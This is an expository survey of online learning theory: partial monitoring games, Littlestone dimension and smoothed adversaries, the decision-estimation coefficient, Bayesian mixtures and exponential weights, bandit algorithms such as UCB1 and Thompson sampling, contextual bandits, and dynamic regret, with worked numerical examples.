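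Apple tasting is an old example from this field, which Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2023) describe in *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making*. A grocer can taste an apple, which shows whether it is rotten but makes it unsaleable, or sell it untasted. With the losses below, the game is easy:

| Easy | Apple is sound | Apple is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Taste | loss ½, signal "sound" | loss ½, signal "rotten" |
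| Sell | loss 0, no signal | loss 1, no signal |

Tasting is the better action if more than half the apples are rotten. Suppose the rotten share is below half by a small amount δ. The grocer needs about 1/δ² tastes to discover this, but each taste loses only δ more than selling, so the total loss is about 1/δ. A grocer who never discovers it loses at most δ × T. The worst case is δ = 1/√T, where both losses are about √T. The loss per taste is small exactly when the grocer needs many tastes, whereas the mail filter incurs the full loss for every question it asks.

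In a trivial game, one action is best whatever happens:

| Trivial | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Action A | loss 0, no signal | loss 0, no signal |
| Action B | loss 1, no signal | loss 1, no signal |

The player needs no feedback and has no regret. Kirschner and colleagues use this game to show how much regret depends on the set of environments. If the player must also allow for environments where action B is better, the two-world argument applies and regret is linear.

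### Local and global observability

A game's class depends on which losses the player can compare and which actions make the comparison possible. Each mix of outcomes, such as 70% spam and 30% genuine, has a best action. Two actions a and b are neighbours if the best action can switch directly from one to the other as the mix changes. Let N(a, b) contain a, b and any other action that is best at every mix where a and b are both best.

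A game is globally observable if, for all neighbours a and b, there is a function v of actions and signals such that

Σ_d v(d, signal(d, i)) = loss(a, i) − loss(b, i) for every outcome i,

where the sum runs over all actions d. In words, the player can work out the difference between the two losses from the signals, possibly by combining several actions. The game is locally observable if v can be zero for every action outside N(a, b), so that the player can compare a and b using only actions that are as good as they are when the choice between them is close. A player who takes action d with probability P(d) and computes v(d, signal)/P(d) gets the correct difference on average.

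Games with no neighbouring actions are trivial, and locally observable games with neighbouring actions are easy. Games that are globally but not locally observable are hard, and all others are hopeless. In the mail filter, v(ask, "spam") = −1 and v(ask, "genuine") = 1 give the difference between the two labels' losses, so the game is globally observable. It isn't locally observable, because asking is never the best action. An optimistic policy takes only actions that might still be best, so it would never ask and would have linear regret.

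Lattimore and Szepesvári vary the loss the filter incurs by asking. The filter's regret is of order T^(2/3) when this loss is above ½ and of order √T when it is above zero but no more than ½. At zero there is no regret, because the filter can always ask. At exactly ½, asking has the same expected loss as either label when half the messages are spam, and a higher expected loss than the better label otherwise. Earlier work had left such "degenerate" games unclassified, because an action that is never the only best one can still supply the information that makes a game easy.

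The classification extends to some games with infinitely many outcomes. In *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring*, Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi (2025) obtain the rates √T and T^(2/3) when losses and signals are both linear in the hidden outcome. Each action then has a vector that determines its loss, and the test is whether the difference between two such vectors is a linear combination of the vectors that determine the signals. Without linearity, the four classes no longer cover every game. Di Gennaro and colleagues cite Lattimore's result that for every exponent p between ½ and 1, some game has a minimax regret of about T^p.

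### When there are too many rules

Regret can be linear even with full feedback if the oracle can choose from too rich a set of rules. Suppose that in each round the player sees a case, predicts whether its label is 0 or 1, and then learns the correct label. The oracle uses the best rule from a given set. The regret bound for exponential weights grows with the logarithm of the number of rules, so it gives no guarantee if the set is infinite.

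In ordinary statistical learning, where cases are independent draws from one distribution, the relevant measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the rules can label in every possible way. Threshold rules, which give the label 1 to every number at or above some cut-off, have a VC dimension of one. They can give a single number either label, but they can't label a smaller number 1 and a larger one 0. A threshold is therefore easy to learn from independent draws.

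An adversary who chooses the cases can make a threshold impossible to learn, as Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2026) recall in *Oracle-efficient Hybrid Learning with Constrained Adversaries*. The adversary presents ½ and picks its label by flipping a fair coin. If the label is 1, the threshold is at most ½, and the next case is ¼. If it is 0, the threshold is above ½, and the next case is ¾. The adversary keeps presenting the midpoint of the interval that still contains the threshold. The player is guessing coin flips, so it makes T/2 mistakes on average over T rounds. Some threshold fits every label, so the expected regret is also T/2.

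The possible sequences of cases form a binary tree, with one branch for each label. The Littlestone dimension of a set of rules is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from the root to a leaf fits some rule. The minimax regret over T rounds is of order √(d × T) if the dimension is a finite number d, and linear in T if it is infinite. Thresholds on the real line have infinite dimension. With only a million possible cut-offs, the dimension is 19, so an adversary can force mistakes by halving for at most 19 rounds. Whether thresholds are learnable against an adversary therefore depends on how finely the cases are measured.

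Sequential Rademacher complexity extends the idea to numerical predictions. Let ε₁, ..., ε_T be independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the case x_t in each round depend on the earlier signs. The complexity is

max over trees x of E[max over rules f of Σ_t ε_t × f(x_t)].

Sequential complexity measures how well the rules can match random noise when an adversary chooses each case after seeing the noise so far. For thresholds and 10,000 rounds, the halving tree gives a value of 5,000. If the cases are fixed in advance, the value is only about 79. *Competing With Strategies* (Han, Rakhlin and Sridharan, 2013) proves that the minimax regret is at most twice the sequential complexity, even when the oracle chooses among strategies that react to past outcomes. The proof shows that a good policy exists without constructing one, but the paper also gives algorithms derived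 from the same quantity in several cases.

### Limiting the adversary

The halving attack needs cases of unlimited precision, so a little randomness in the cases defeats it. In each round, a smoothed adversary chooses the distribution from which the case is drawn. This distribution can't give any set of cases more than 1/σ times its probability under a fixed base distribution. If the base distribution is uniform between 0 and 1 and σ = 0.01, the adversary has to spread each case over at least 1% of the range. After 17 halvings, the interval containing the cut-off is so short that the next case falls into it with probability below 0.1%, and the player already knows the label of any case outside it.

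A player who knows the base distribution can replace the infinite set of thresholds with a grid of spacing σ/T. Each gap in the grid receives at most one case on average over the whole run, and even the fullest gap is likely to receive only a handful. Some threshold on the grid therefore does almost as well as the best of all thresholds. For 10,000 rounds and σ = 0.01, the grid has a million thresholds, and exponential weights has regret of at most about 263 against the best threshold on the grid, compared with 5,000 under the halving attack.

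The result holds for any set of rules with a finite VC dimension. *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025) gives the bound √(T × VC × log(T/σ)), where VC is the VC dimension. A similar result holds for numerical predictions, and *Transductive and Learning-Augmented Online Regression* (2025) concludes that smoothing makes online learning as easy as learning from a fixed batch of data. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (2025) studies more general restrictions on the adversary's distributions and recovers the smoothed bounds up to logarithmic factors.

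The player rarely knows the base distribution in practice, but this matters little for classification. *Oracle-Efficient and Parameter-Free Agnostic Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) gives an algorithm with sublinear regret for any unknown base distribution. Its regret has the optimal dependence on T and σ, and exceeds the optimal rate only by a factor of the square root of the VC dimension. The algorithm is efficient if the player can quickly find the rule that best fits a given set of data. However, the effect of not knowing the base distribution depends on the loss function. In *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure*, Liu and Roy (2026) prove that it makes the problem harder when players predict probabilities and their loss is the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome.

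Another option is hybrid learning, in which cases are independent draws from an unknown distribution while an adversary chooses the labels. Okoroafor and colleagues report that algorithms have achieved regret of order √(d × T × log T) for rules of VC dimension d since 2009, but that these algorithms are too slow for large sets of rules. The first efficient algorithm, from 2024, has regret of order T^(3/4). Their own efficient algorithm has regret of about √T, provided that the adversary's labels also come from a set of limited complexity.

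### The decision-estimation coefficient

Partial monitoring deals with limited feedback, and the Littlestone dimension deals with rich sets of rules. The decision-estimation coefficient (DEC) handles both together, as well as problems in which actions change the state. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) introduced the DEC as a counterpart to the VC dimension for players who gather their own data. The player has a class of models, one of which is true, and each model gives the distribution of rewards and observations for every decision. Regret is measured against a model oracle.

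Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, define a version with a hard limit on information. Apart from a technical detail, it is

dec(ε) = max over R of min over p of max over M of the expected regret under M,

where M ranges over the models whose average squared Hellinger distance from R is at most ε² when decisions follow p. The reference model R stands for the player's current estimate and can be a mixture of models. The player chooses p, a probability distribution over decisions. The squared Hellinger distance measures how easily observations distinguish two models, and it is zero if they produce identical observations. The coefficient is therefore the regret that the player risks in one round from models that the round's data would barely distinguish from the estimate.

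If p always selects the best decision under R, regret is low when R is correct, but a very different model may go undetected. Spreading p over more decisions gives up some reward but leaves fewer models undetected. The basic theory assumes that the player sees the rewards, but later work extends it to partial monitoring. In the mail filter example, suppose R is a model in which half the messages are spam, and the filter asks with probability q and otherwise picks a label at random. Asking adds q/2 to the expected loss per message. A model in which the share of spam differs from one half by δ is at a squared distance of about q × δ² from R, so it stays undetected if δ is at most ε/√q. Random labels lose δ per message under such a model, which can be as much as ε/√q. The sum q/2 + ε/√q is smallest when q = ε^(2/3). With ε = 0.001, the filter asks about 1% of messages and risks a loss of 0.015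 per message.

Multiplying the coefficient at ε = 1/√T by T gives the regret rate. For a million messages, ε is 0.001 and the result is 15,000, as in the earlier calculation. For the two coins, the coefficient is proportional to ε, so regret grows as √T. Without the option of asking, the coefficient stays at about ½ however small ε is, so regret is linear.

Foster and colleagues prove bounds of this form for every class of models. Up to logarithmic factors, every policy has regret of at least T × dec(1/√T) under some model, and their algorithm has regret of at most T × dec(√(Est/T)). Est is the estimation complexity, the total squared error the player makes while learning the model. For a finite class, Est is at most the logarithm of the number of models.

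An earlier version of the coefficient shows where Est comes from. It replaces the hard limit by a penalty of γ times the squared distance. By definition, the regret in each round is then at most this coefficient plus γ times the squared error of the current estimate. Adding up the rounds gives

regret ≤ T × dec_γ + γ × Est.

A larger γ reduces the first term and increases the second. For a bandit with K actions, dec_γ is of order K/γ, and the best γ gives regret of order √(K × T × Est).

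Est appears only in the upper bound, and Foster and colleagues leave this gap open. If the coefficient is proportional to ε, the bounds differ by a factor of √Est, which is at most about 3.7 for a million models. But if the logarithm of the number of models is as large as T, the upper bound is no better than linear, even though the player may need to know very little about the model to choose well. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, regard the theory as essentially complete for contextual bandits, where each round involves a single decision. They describe reinforcement learning, where decisions have consequences over many steps, as the current frontier.

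### Model-free, adversarial and robust versions

*An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2025) makes estimation easier by estimating only value functions, which give the total reward obtainable from each state and action, instead of the full model. Its bounds depend on the number of candidate value functions, which can be far smaller than the number of models. In one standard class of reinforcement learning problems, it improves the rate for this kind of method from T^(2/3) to √T, which other methods had already reached. It also gives the first sublinear bounds of this kind for problems in which an adversary changes the rewards and the player sees only the rewards received, provided the rewards are linear in known features. The general gap between the upper and lower bounds remains.

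An adversary who can change the whole model from round to round is much harder to handle. The adversary can switch at random between models to produce observations that match those of a different mixture with a different best decision. The relevant coefficient is then the one for all mixtures of models, and Liu and colleagues note that it is often too large to be useful in reinforcement learning. *Decision Making in Changing Environments* (Chen and Rakhlin, 2025) studies the intermediate case, where the adversary can change the model only within some constraint. The player doesn't know the constraint but has a list of possible ones. The paper's upper and lower bounds use the coefficient for the mixtures that each constraint allows, so a tighter constraint can lower regret. Special cases include smoothed adversaries and adversaries who corrupt a fixed share of the observations. The upper bound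 still includes an estimation term, which now depends on the number of constraints and the number of decisions.

All these results assume that the true model, or the true constraint, is on the player's list. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) weakens this assumption by letting a model give a set of possible distributions for each action. A household robot, for example, might predict precisely how objects move but only roughly how people behave. Nature can pick any distribution from the set in each round, even in response to the player's past actions. The benchmark is the best reward that a player who knew the sets could guarantee, because regret against the best fixed action can grow exponentially with the number of steps in such problems.

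Appel and Kosoy's version of the coefficient determines whether some policy can achieve regret of order T^q with q below 1. Such a policy exists if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimation errors grow sublinearly, but not if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε. The exact rate is less certain than in the standard theory. For example, if the coefficient shrinks like √ε, the upper bound is of order T^(3/4), ignoring estimation errors, while the lower bound is of order √T.

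## Learning as well as an oracle that knows the model

How much a learner loses to a model oracle depends mainly on what the learner sees after each round. A weather forecaster with N candidate models sees the weather whatever the forecast was, and can keep total regret to log N. An investor who holds one of N funds can look up the returns of all the others, and can keep total regret over T rounds to the order of √(T × log N). A doctor with N candidate treatments sees only how a patient responds to the one given, and can keep total regret to the order of √(N × T).

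### Predicting with a Bayesian mixture

In each round, a forecaster gives a probability to every possible next outcome and then sees the outcome. The log loss is −log p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. If it rains, a forecast of 90% for rain has a loss of 0.105 and a forecast of 10% has a loss of 2.303. These losses use natural logarithms, so their unit is the nat.

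The forecaster has a list of models, each of which assigns a probability to every sequence of outcomes. Each model ν has a positive prior weight w(ν), and the weights add up to one. The Bayesian mixture is the weighted average

ξ(x₁ ... x_T) = Σ_ν w(ν) × ν(x₁ ... x_T).

The forecaster averages the models' predictions using their current weights. After seeing the outcome, the forecaster multiplies each model's weight by the probability that model gave the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to one.

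The regret bound follows in one line. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them, so if μ is the true model and w its prior weight, then ξ(x₁ ... x_T) ≥ w × μ(x₁ ... x_T). Taking negative logarithms gives

log loss of the mixture ≤ log loss of μ + log(1/w).

If the true model is one of 1,000 with equal weights, the regret is at most log 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, regardless of the number of rounds. This bound holds for every sequence, not only on average.

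The total regret is bounded because, at any time, the regret so far equals the logarithm of the ratio of the true model's current weight to its prior weight. The mixture falls further behind the oracle only in rounds that raise the true model's weight. Since that weight cannot exceed 1, a weight that starts at 1/1,000 can rise at most a thousandfold, which limits the regret to log 1,000.

Forecasts usually serve some decision. Hutter, in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, gives the example of someone who must choose between an umbrella and sunglasses. The umbrella has a loss of 0.1 in sunshine and 0.3 in rain, and the sunglasses have a loss of 0 in sunshine and 1 in rain. The umbrella is the better choice when the chance of rain exceeds 12.5%, so a wrong forecast does harm only if it falls on the wrong side of that line. For any losses between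 0 and 1, a player who minimises expected loss under the mixture has a regret of at most

2D + 2√(L × D), where D = log(1/w)

and L is the expected total loss of an oracle that knows μ. With w = 1/1,000 and L = 1,000, this is about 180. The bound is no longer constant because log loss penalises a small error in a probability roughly by its square, while the loss from a decision can be proportional to the error itself. Many small errors can have a small sum of squares and still add up to a large total.

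If the true model is deterministic, a player who always guesses the most probable outcome makes at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, because each mistake means the mixture gave the actual outcome a probability of ½ or less. This limit is 9 mistakes for 1,000 equally weighted models. For the million possible cut-offs in the threshold problem, it is 19, which is exactly the number an adversary can force.

### Every computable model at once

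Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 to include all computable models on the list. In the version Hutter analyses, a model's weight is 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. The regret in log loss is at most K × log 2, where K is the value for the true model. If the shortest program for the true model has 1,000 bits, the forecaster's total log loss is at most 693 nats more than that of an oracle that knew the model from the start, however long the sequence is.

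The bound holds only if the outcomes come from a distribution on the list, though Hutter considers this a weak assumption when the list contains everything computable. The forecasts must also not influence the outcomes, which excludes most problems where actions change the state. The mixture is not computable. A computer can approximate it ever more closely, but can't compute how close the approximation is. The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, so the bound has little meaning for short sequences.

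Real forecasters use shorter lists, which may leave out the true model. Hutter shows that if the closest model on the list has a total relative entropy of c from the truth, the regret bound rises by c. Suppose a coin lands heads 55% of the time and the list contains only 50% and 60%. Either model loses about 0.005 nats per toss, so the loss grows linearly and reaches about 50 nats after 10,000 tosses. Putting every possible bias on the list, with a uniform prior, reduces the regret after T tosses to at most log(T + 1), or 9.2 nats for 10,000 tosses. This bound still grows slowly because more tosses make it possible to distinguish biases that are closer together.

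### Exponential weights

The investor with many funds may not have a credible model of their returns. Suppose there are N actions, each with a loss between 0 and 1 in every round. The losses can follow any pattern, and the player sees all N of them after each round. Researchers call this "prediction with expert advice" because each action can stand for following one expert.

The obvious rule, taking the action with the lowest total loss so far, can fail badly, as Foster and Rakhlin show with the alternating coin. Suppose the coin starts with heads and the player guesses tails whenever the two sides are level. The first guess is tails, which is wrong. Heads is now ahead, so the player guesses heads in the second round, when the coin lands tails. The two sides are then level again and the pattern repeats, so the player is wrong in all T rounds, while either fixed guess is wrong in only T/2.

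Exponential weights avoids this by moving gradually:

1. Give each action a weight of 1.
2. In each round, pick an action at random with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After seeing the losses, multiply each action's weight by exp(−η × its loss), where η is a fixed learning rate.

The proof tracks W, the sum of the weights, which starts at N. In one round, W is multiplied by the average of exp(−η × loss) over the player's random choice. By a lemma of Hoeffding, this factor is at most exp(−η × ℓ + η²/8), where ℓ is the player's expected loss in that round. If the player's expected losses add up to P, then after T rounds

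log W ≤ log N − η × P + η² × T/8.

W is also at least as large as the weight of the best action, which is exp(−η × B) if that action's losses add up to B. Therefore −η × B ≤ log W, and rearranging gives

P − B ≤ (log N)/η + η × T/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 × log N/T), where it equals √(T × log N/2).

For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, η is about 0.043, and the two terms contribute about 54 each to the bound of 107. With this learning rate, one extra unit of loss reduces an action's weight by about 4%, so a single bad round has little effect on the player's choices. An action that has fallen 100 units behind the leader is 1.4% as likely to be chosen as the leader. A player who doesn't know T can plan for one round, then two, then four and so on, restarting the algorithm each time. This multiplies the bound by at most 3.42.

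The Bayesian mixture is the special case with log loss and η = 1, where multiplying a weight by exp(−loss) means multiplying it by the probability its model gave the outcome, as in Bayes's rule. The mixture's regret doesn't grow with T because the forecaster can average the models' predictions instead of picking one at random. Foster and Rakhlin explain that this also works for squared error, where a suitable combined forecast has regret of order log N.

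### A benchmark that knows less than the model

The bound of 107 applies to regret against the best fixed action, not against an oracle that knows the model. On the alternating coin, exponential weights with two fixed guesses is right about half the time and has almost no regret against the better guess, while an oracle that knows the pattern is always right. The bound extends to the model oracle only if that oracle would take the same action in every round, as it does when each action's losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The best action in hindsight then has an expected total loss no higher than the action with the lowest mean, so the bound also holds against the oracle.

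Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi (2012), in *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems*, call regret against the action with the best mean "pseudo-regret". They prefer it for random rewards because, as in the fair-coin game, regret against the best action in hindsight is generally of order √T even for a player who makes no mistakes. They also warn that comparison in hindsight is ambiguous when an opponent reacts to the player. For example, a trader might compare a varied strategy with "always buy" using the prices that occurred, but always buying might have changed those prices.

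### Greedy choice can lock in a mistake

The doctor's problem is a multi-armed bandit, named after an old term for a slot machine. The player chooses among K actions and sees only the reward of the action taken. Each action's rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are drawn from its own unknown distribution. The model oracle always takes the action with the highest mean, so regret is Lai and Robbins's sum, over the inferior actions, of each action's gap Δ from the highest mean multiplied by the expected number of times the player takes it.

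Foster and Rakhlin use two actions to show that a greedy player can have linear regret. Action A always gives a reward of ½. Action B gives 1 with probability ¾ and otherwise 0. The player tries each once and from then on takes the action with the higher average. With probability ¼, B gives 0 on its first trial, which puts its average below A's, and the player never tries B again. The same happens if later failures pull B's average below ½. If the player stays with B when the averages are equal, the chance of getting stuck with A is one in three. Each round with A loses ¼ on average, so expected regret over T rounds is about T/12, or 833 over 10,000 rounds.

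If the player had seen both rewards in every round, the average for B would have recovered. With bandit feedback, the player corrects an estimate that is too high by continuing to take that action and seeing its rewards, but an estimate that is too low can last forever because the player may stop taking the action.

### Explore-then-commit

The simplest remedy separates learning from earning:

1. Take each action m times.
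2. Take the action with the best average in all remaining rounds.

With two actions and a gap of Δ, the exploration loses m × Δ. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded independent quantities is likely to stray from its mean, shows that the player commits to the worse action with probability at most exp(−mΔ²/2). The regret is therefore at most

m × Δ + T × Δ × exp(−mΔ²/2).

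For a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the best choice is m = 782, which gives a bound of 98. More generally, a player who knows the gap can choose m so that regret grows only like log T.

But m depends on the gap, which the player doesn't know. If the gap is actually 0.5, 782 trials of the worse action lose 391, whereas 57 trials would have kept the total below 33. Without knowledge of the gap, the best fixed schedule uses on the order of T^(2/3) exploratory rounds, and regret is of order K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. The mail filter that incurs a loss for each question has the same rate in T. So does ε-greedy, another common policy, which picks an action at random in a small share ε of rounds and the action that looks best so far in the others. Foster and Rakhlin attribute its rate to exploring all actions equally, including those already clearly bad.

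### UCB1 and its proof

UCB1 adapts its exploration to the data. UCB stands for "upper confidence bound", the device that Lai and Robbins introduced. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, turned it into a simple policy with a guarantee at every horizon and for any bounded rewards:

1. Take each action once.
2. In round t, give each action an index equal to its average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 × log t/n), where n is the number of times the player has taken it.
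3. Take the action with the highest index.

An action's bonus shrinks when the player takes it and slowly grows while the player takes other actions. In the example where greedy choice gets stuck, B averages 0 after one trial, but UCB1 tries it again in round 5.

To bound the regret, consider an inferior action with gap Δ that the player has already taken at least 8 × log T/Δ² times. Its bonus is then at most Δ/2. If the player takes it again in round t, at least one of two unlikely events must have occurred:

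- The average of the best action is below its mean by at least its bonus.
- The average of the inferior action is above its mean by at least its bonus.

Otherwise, the best action's index would be above its mean, and the inferior action's index would be below its own mean plus two bonuses, which is at most the best action's mean. The player would then have chosen the best action.

By Hoeffding's inequality, an average of n rewards misses its mean by c or more in a given direction with probability at most exp(−2nc²). With c = √(2 × log t/n), this equals 1/t⁴ whatever n is. The numbers of trials are themselves random, so the proof adds up the probabilities for every pair of values they could have. There are fewer than t² pairs, which gives a total of at most t² × 2/t⁴ = 2/t². Summed over all rounds, this is at most π²/3. The player therefore takes the inferior action at most 8 × log T/Δ² +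 1 + π²/3 times in expectation. Multiplying by the gap and adding up the inferior actions gives

R(T) ≤ Σ_i (8 × log T)/Δ_i + (1 + π²/3) × Σ_i Δ_i.

The constants depend on the size of the bonus. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi analyse a bonus of √(α × log t/(2n)) for any α above 2, and UCB1 is the case α = 4. They bound the regret from each inferior action by 2α × log T/Δ + α/(α − 2). Lowering α from 4 to 2.1 nearly halves the first term, from 8 to 4.2 times log T/Δ, but raises the second from 2 to 21.

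The bound grows without limit as a gap approaches zero, even though an action with a tiny gap adds little regret. Splitting the actions at a cut-off gap δ avoids this problem. Actions with gaps below δ lose at most δ × T altogether, and each of the others loses at most 8 × log T/δ plus a small constant. With the best cut-off, the regret is at most √(32 × K × T × log T) plus a term proportional to K, whatever the gaps are.

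### Posterior sampling

William Thompson proposed the oldest bandit policy in 1933, for assigning patients to treatments in clinical trials. It is now called posterior sampling or Thompson sampling:

1. Start with a prior distribution over models.
2. In each round, draw one model at random from the current posterior distribution.
3. Take the action that would be best if that model were true.
4. Update the posterior with the observed reward.

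For coins with a uniform prior, this means drawing a probability of heads for each coin from a beta distribution and tossing the coin with the highest draw. Suppose coin A has landed heads in 8 of 10 tosses and coin B in 1 of 2. The player then tosses B with a probability of about 18%, which is the posterior probability that B is the better coin, so the player explores less as evidence accumulates.

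Foster and Rakhlin prove a bound on Bayesian regret. In each round, the action taken has the same distribution, given the data, as the best action, so the round's expected regret is at most √(K × E), where E is the expected squared error in the player's estimate for the action taken. A large error means the reward will be informative, so E is at most a constant times the information the player expects to gain. The total information gained can't exceed the initial uncertainty, which is at most log N for N possible models, as in the mixture bound. Adding up the rounds gives regret of order √(K × T × log N). A refined proof counts only information about which action is best and gives √(K × T × log K), which is about 480 for ten actions and 10,000 rounds.

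### Limits for every bandit policy

Lai and Robbins's lower bound applies to any policy whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T in every environment. As T grows, the regret of such a policy is at least about

log T × Σ_i Δ_i/D_i,

where D_i is the relative entropy between the rewards of inferior action i and those of the best action. The reason is a two-world argument: a policy that takes action i much less than log T/D_i times can't be sure enough that i isn't the best. For coins that land heads 50% and 60% of the time, the limit is 4.9 × log T. The leading term for UCB1 is 80 × log T, about 16 times as much, and it exceeds the largest possible regret at 1,000 rounds. A variant called KL-UCB, which builds its confidence bounds from relative entropy, reaches the limit for coins.

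The other lower bound concerns the worst environment for a given horizon T. Every policy has regret of at least a constant times √(K × T) in some environment. If one of K actions is better than the rest by about √(K/T), a player who divides T rounds among them has only about T/K trials of each, too few to find the better one. The number of actions matters much more here than with full feedback. For 1,000 actions and 10,000 rounds, √(K × T) is 3,162, while the exponential-weights bound is 186.

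Gu, Han and Qian (2025), in *Evolution of Information in Interactive Decision Making*, recount an earlier finding that the best achievable regret grows linearly at first, then like √T and finally like log T, which links the two lower bounds. They study K actions, one of which is better than the others by Δ. Finding it takes on the order of K/Δ² trials if the player can drop unpromising actions early, but K × log K/Δ² if the player fixes the trials in advance. They also credit Audibert and Bubeck with introducing, in 2009, the first policies to reach √(K × T) regret without a logarithmic factor.

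### What each policy needs to know

| Policy | Needs to know | Regret | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore-then-commit | Horizon; gap for the log T rate | T^(2/3) if the gap is unknown | Never corrects a wrong commitment |
| UCB1 | Range of the rewards | log T for fixed gaps; √(KT log T) in the worst case | Explores too much if the range is too wide |
| Posterior sampling | Prior and form of the reward distributions | √(KT log K) on average over the prior | A prior that excludes the truth |

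UCB1 needs the least information, but its bound depends on the assumed range of rewards. If a shop scales its rewards as though a sale could bring in $1,000 when the maximum is $100, every gap becomes ten times smaller and the bound on the number of trials about a hundred times larger. Posterior sampling can use more detailed knowledge, but errors in that knowledge do more harm. A player whose prior rules out any mean above ½ for action B will never prefer it to a sure ½, even if its true mean is ¾.

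All three policies rely on rewards with fixed distributions. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe the alternative as a rigged casino, where the owner sets every payout. UCB1 doesn't randomise except perhaps to break ties, so an owner who knows the policy can work out the player's next choice and make it pay nothing. Exp3, a version of exponential weights for bandits, protects the player by randomising. It divides each observed loss by the probability of the action taken and counts unobserved losses as zero, so its estimate of each action's loss is correct on average. Its regret against the best fixed action is of order √(K × T × log K), so this protection raises the worst-case rate by at most a factor of √(log K).

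### Contextual bandits

A doctor wants a treatment that suits each patient rather than a single treatment for everyone. In a contextual bandit, the player sees a context, such as a medical history, before choosing one of K actions. The benchmark is the best of N decision rules, each of which assigns an action to every context. The Exp4 algorithm keeps a weight for each rule, and its regret over T rounds is of order √(K × T × log N).

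The regret bound depends on the number of rules, N, only through log N, so a very long list of rules adds little regret. Suppose each rule scores patients on 30 features, with one of ten possible coefficients for each feature. There are 10³⁰ such rules, but log N is only 69. With five treatments and 100,000 patients, √(K × T × log N) is about 5,900, or 0.06 per patient. But no computer can store a separate weight for each of the 10³⁰ rules.

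One way around this is to predict rewards instead of weighing rules. Foster and Rakhlin's SquareCB fits a regression model to past rewards. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, and tries each other action with a lower probability the further its predicted reward is below the highest. Companies including Uber and Expedia have used SquareCB or its exploration rule. Hu, Qian and Simchi-Levi (2026) report in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* that a contextual-bandit algorithm needs to refit its model only of order log log T times if the number of rounds, T, is known in advance. At a million rounds, log log T is 2.6. These methods assume that the regression model can represent the true mean rewards.

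Without such a model, the player can use an optimisation routine that takes a list of contexts and costs and finds the lowest total cost any rule could achieve. When contexts and losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution, researchers obtained the √T rate with such routines in 2014. Adversarial losses were harder. Successive papers from 2016 onwards lowered the rate from T^(3/4) to T^(2/3). Banihashem and Hajiaghayi (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits*, then proved a bound of order

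√(K × T × log(2N)) × log(2KT).

This matches Exp4 up to a logarithmic factor. The adversary may choose any losses as a function of the context and the action, but must fix them before play begins. The contexts must be independent draws from a distribution that the player can also sample.

Their algorithm scores each rule by its estimated past losses, adds random noise at a sample of extra contexts, and follows the rule with the best noisy score. Like Hannan's smoothing, the noise is meant to stop one observation from changing the choice too abruptly. This is harder here because the estimates multiply the observed loss of an action taken 1% of the time by 100. The algorithm therefore adjusts the amount of noise for each context and action by solving a convex optimisation problem based on past observations.

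The algorithm calls the optimisation routine a number of times that is polynomial in T, K and log(2N), whereas Exp4 needs a weight for every rule. But the polynomial is very large. With two actions and only 100 rounds, the algorithm as stated runs about 13 billion simulated trials in each ordinary round to estimate the probabilities of the two actions, and each trial needs several calls to the routine.

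## Keeping up with a changing environment

UCB1 gives a reward from the first round the same weight as one from the latest round. This makes sense if the reward distributions are fixed, but they can change, as when a shop's customers vary with the seasons or a hospital's patients vary with each outbreak. Exponential weights doesn't need fixed distributions, but its guarantee is only relative to the best fixed action, which may do badly when the environment changes.

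### Dynamic regret

*Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) gives an example in which a player picks a number x between −1 and 2 in each of T rounds. The cost is x² in the first half of the run and x² − 2x in the second half. The best action is 0 in the first half and 1 in the second, for a total cost of −T/2. The best fixed action is ½, with a total cost of −T/4. A player who matches the best fixed action therefore has a total cost T/4 higher than that of an oracle that switches once.

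Dynamic regret uses the stronger oracle. If f_t(x) is the expected cost of action x in round t, and x_t is the player's action, then

dynamic regret = E[Σ_t f_t(x_t)] − Σ_t min_x f_t(x).

This "dynamic oracle" is a model oracle for a changing model. It knows the expected cost of every action in every round, but not the random noise. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) that this distinction matters. If the costs are independent draws from one distribution, the environment never changes, and an oracle that picks the best action for each draw is responding only to noise. In the fair-coin game, that oracle would be the path oracle, and regret against it would be T/2.

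### The variation budget

The variation budget V_T limits how much the cost functions can change in total:

Σ_t max_x |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)| ≤ V_T, summing from t = 2 to T.

The environment can use up the budget in a few large jumps or in many small steps. The example above uses 4 units of the budget in a single jump, because the two cost curves differ by 4 at x = 2.

Besbes and colleagues study convex costs with bounded slopes, where the player sees a noisy measurement of either the cost or its slope at the chosen action. They prove that some policy has sublinear dynamic regret whenever V_T is sublinear in T. If V_T is at least a constant fraction of T, every policy has linear regret on some sequence of costs.

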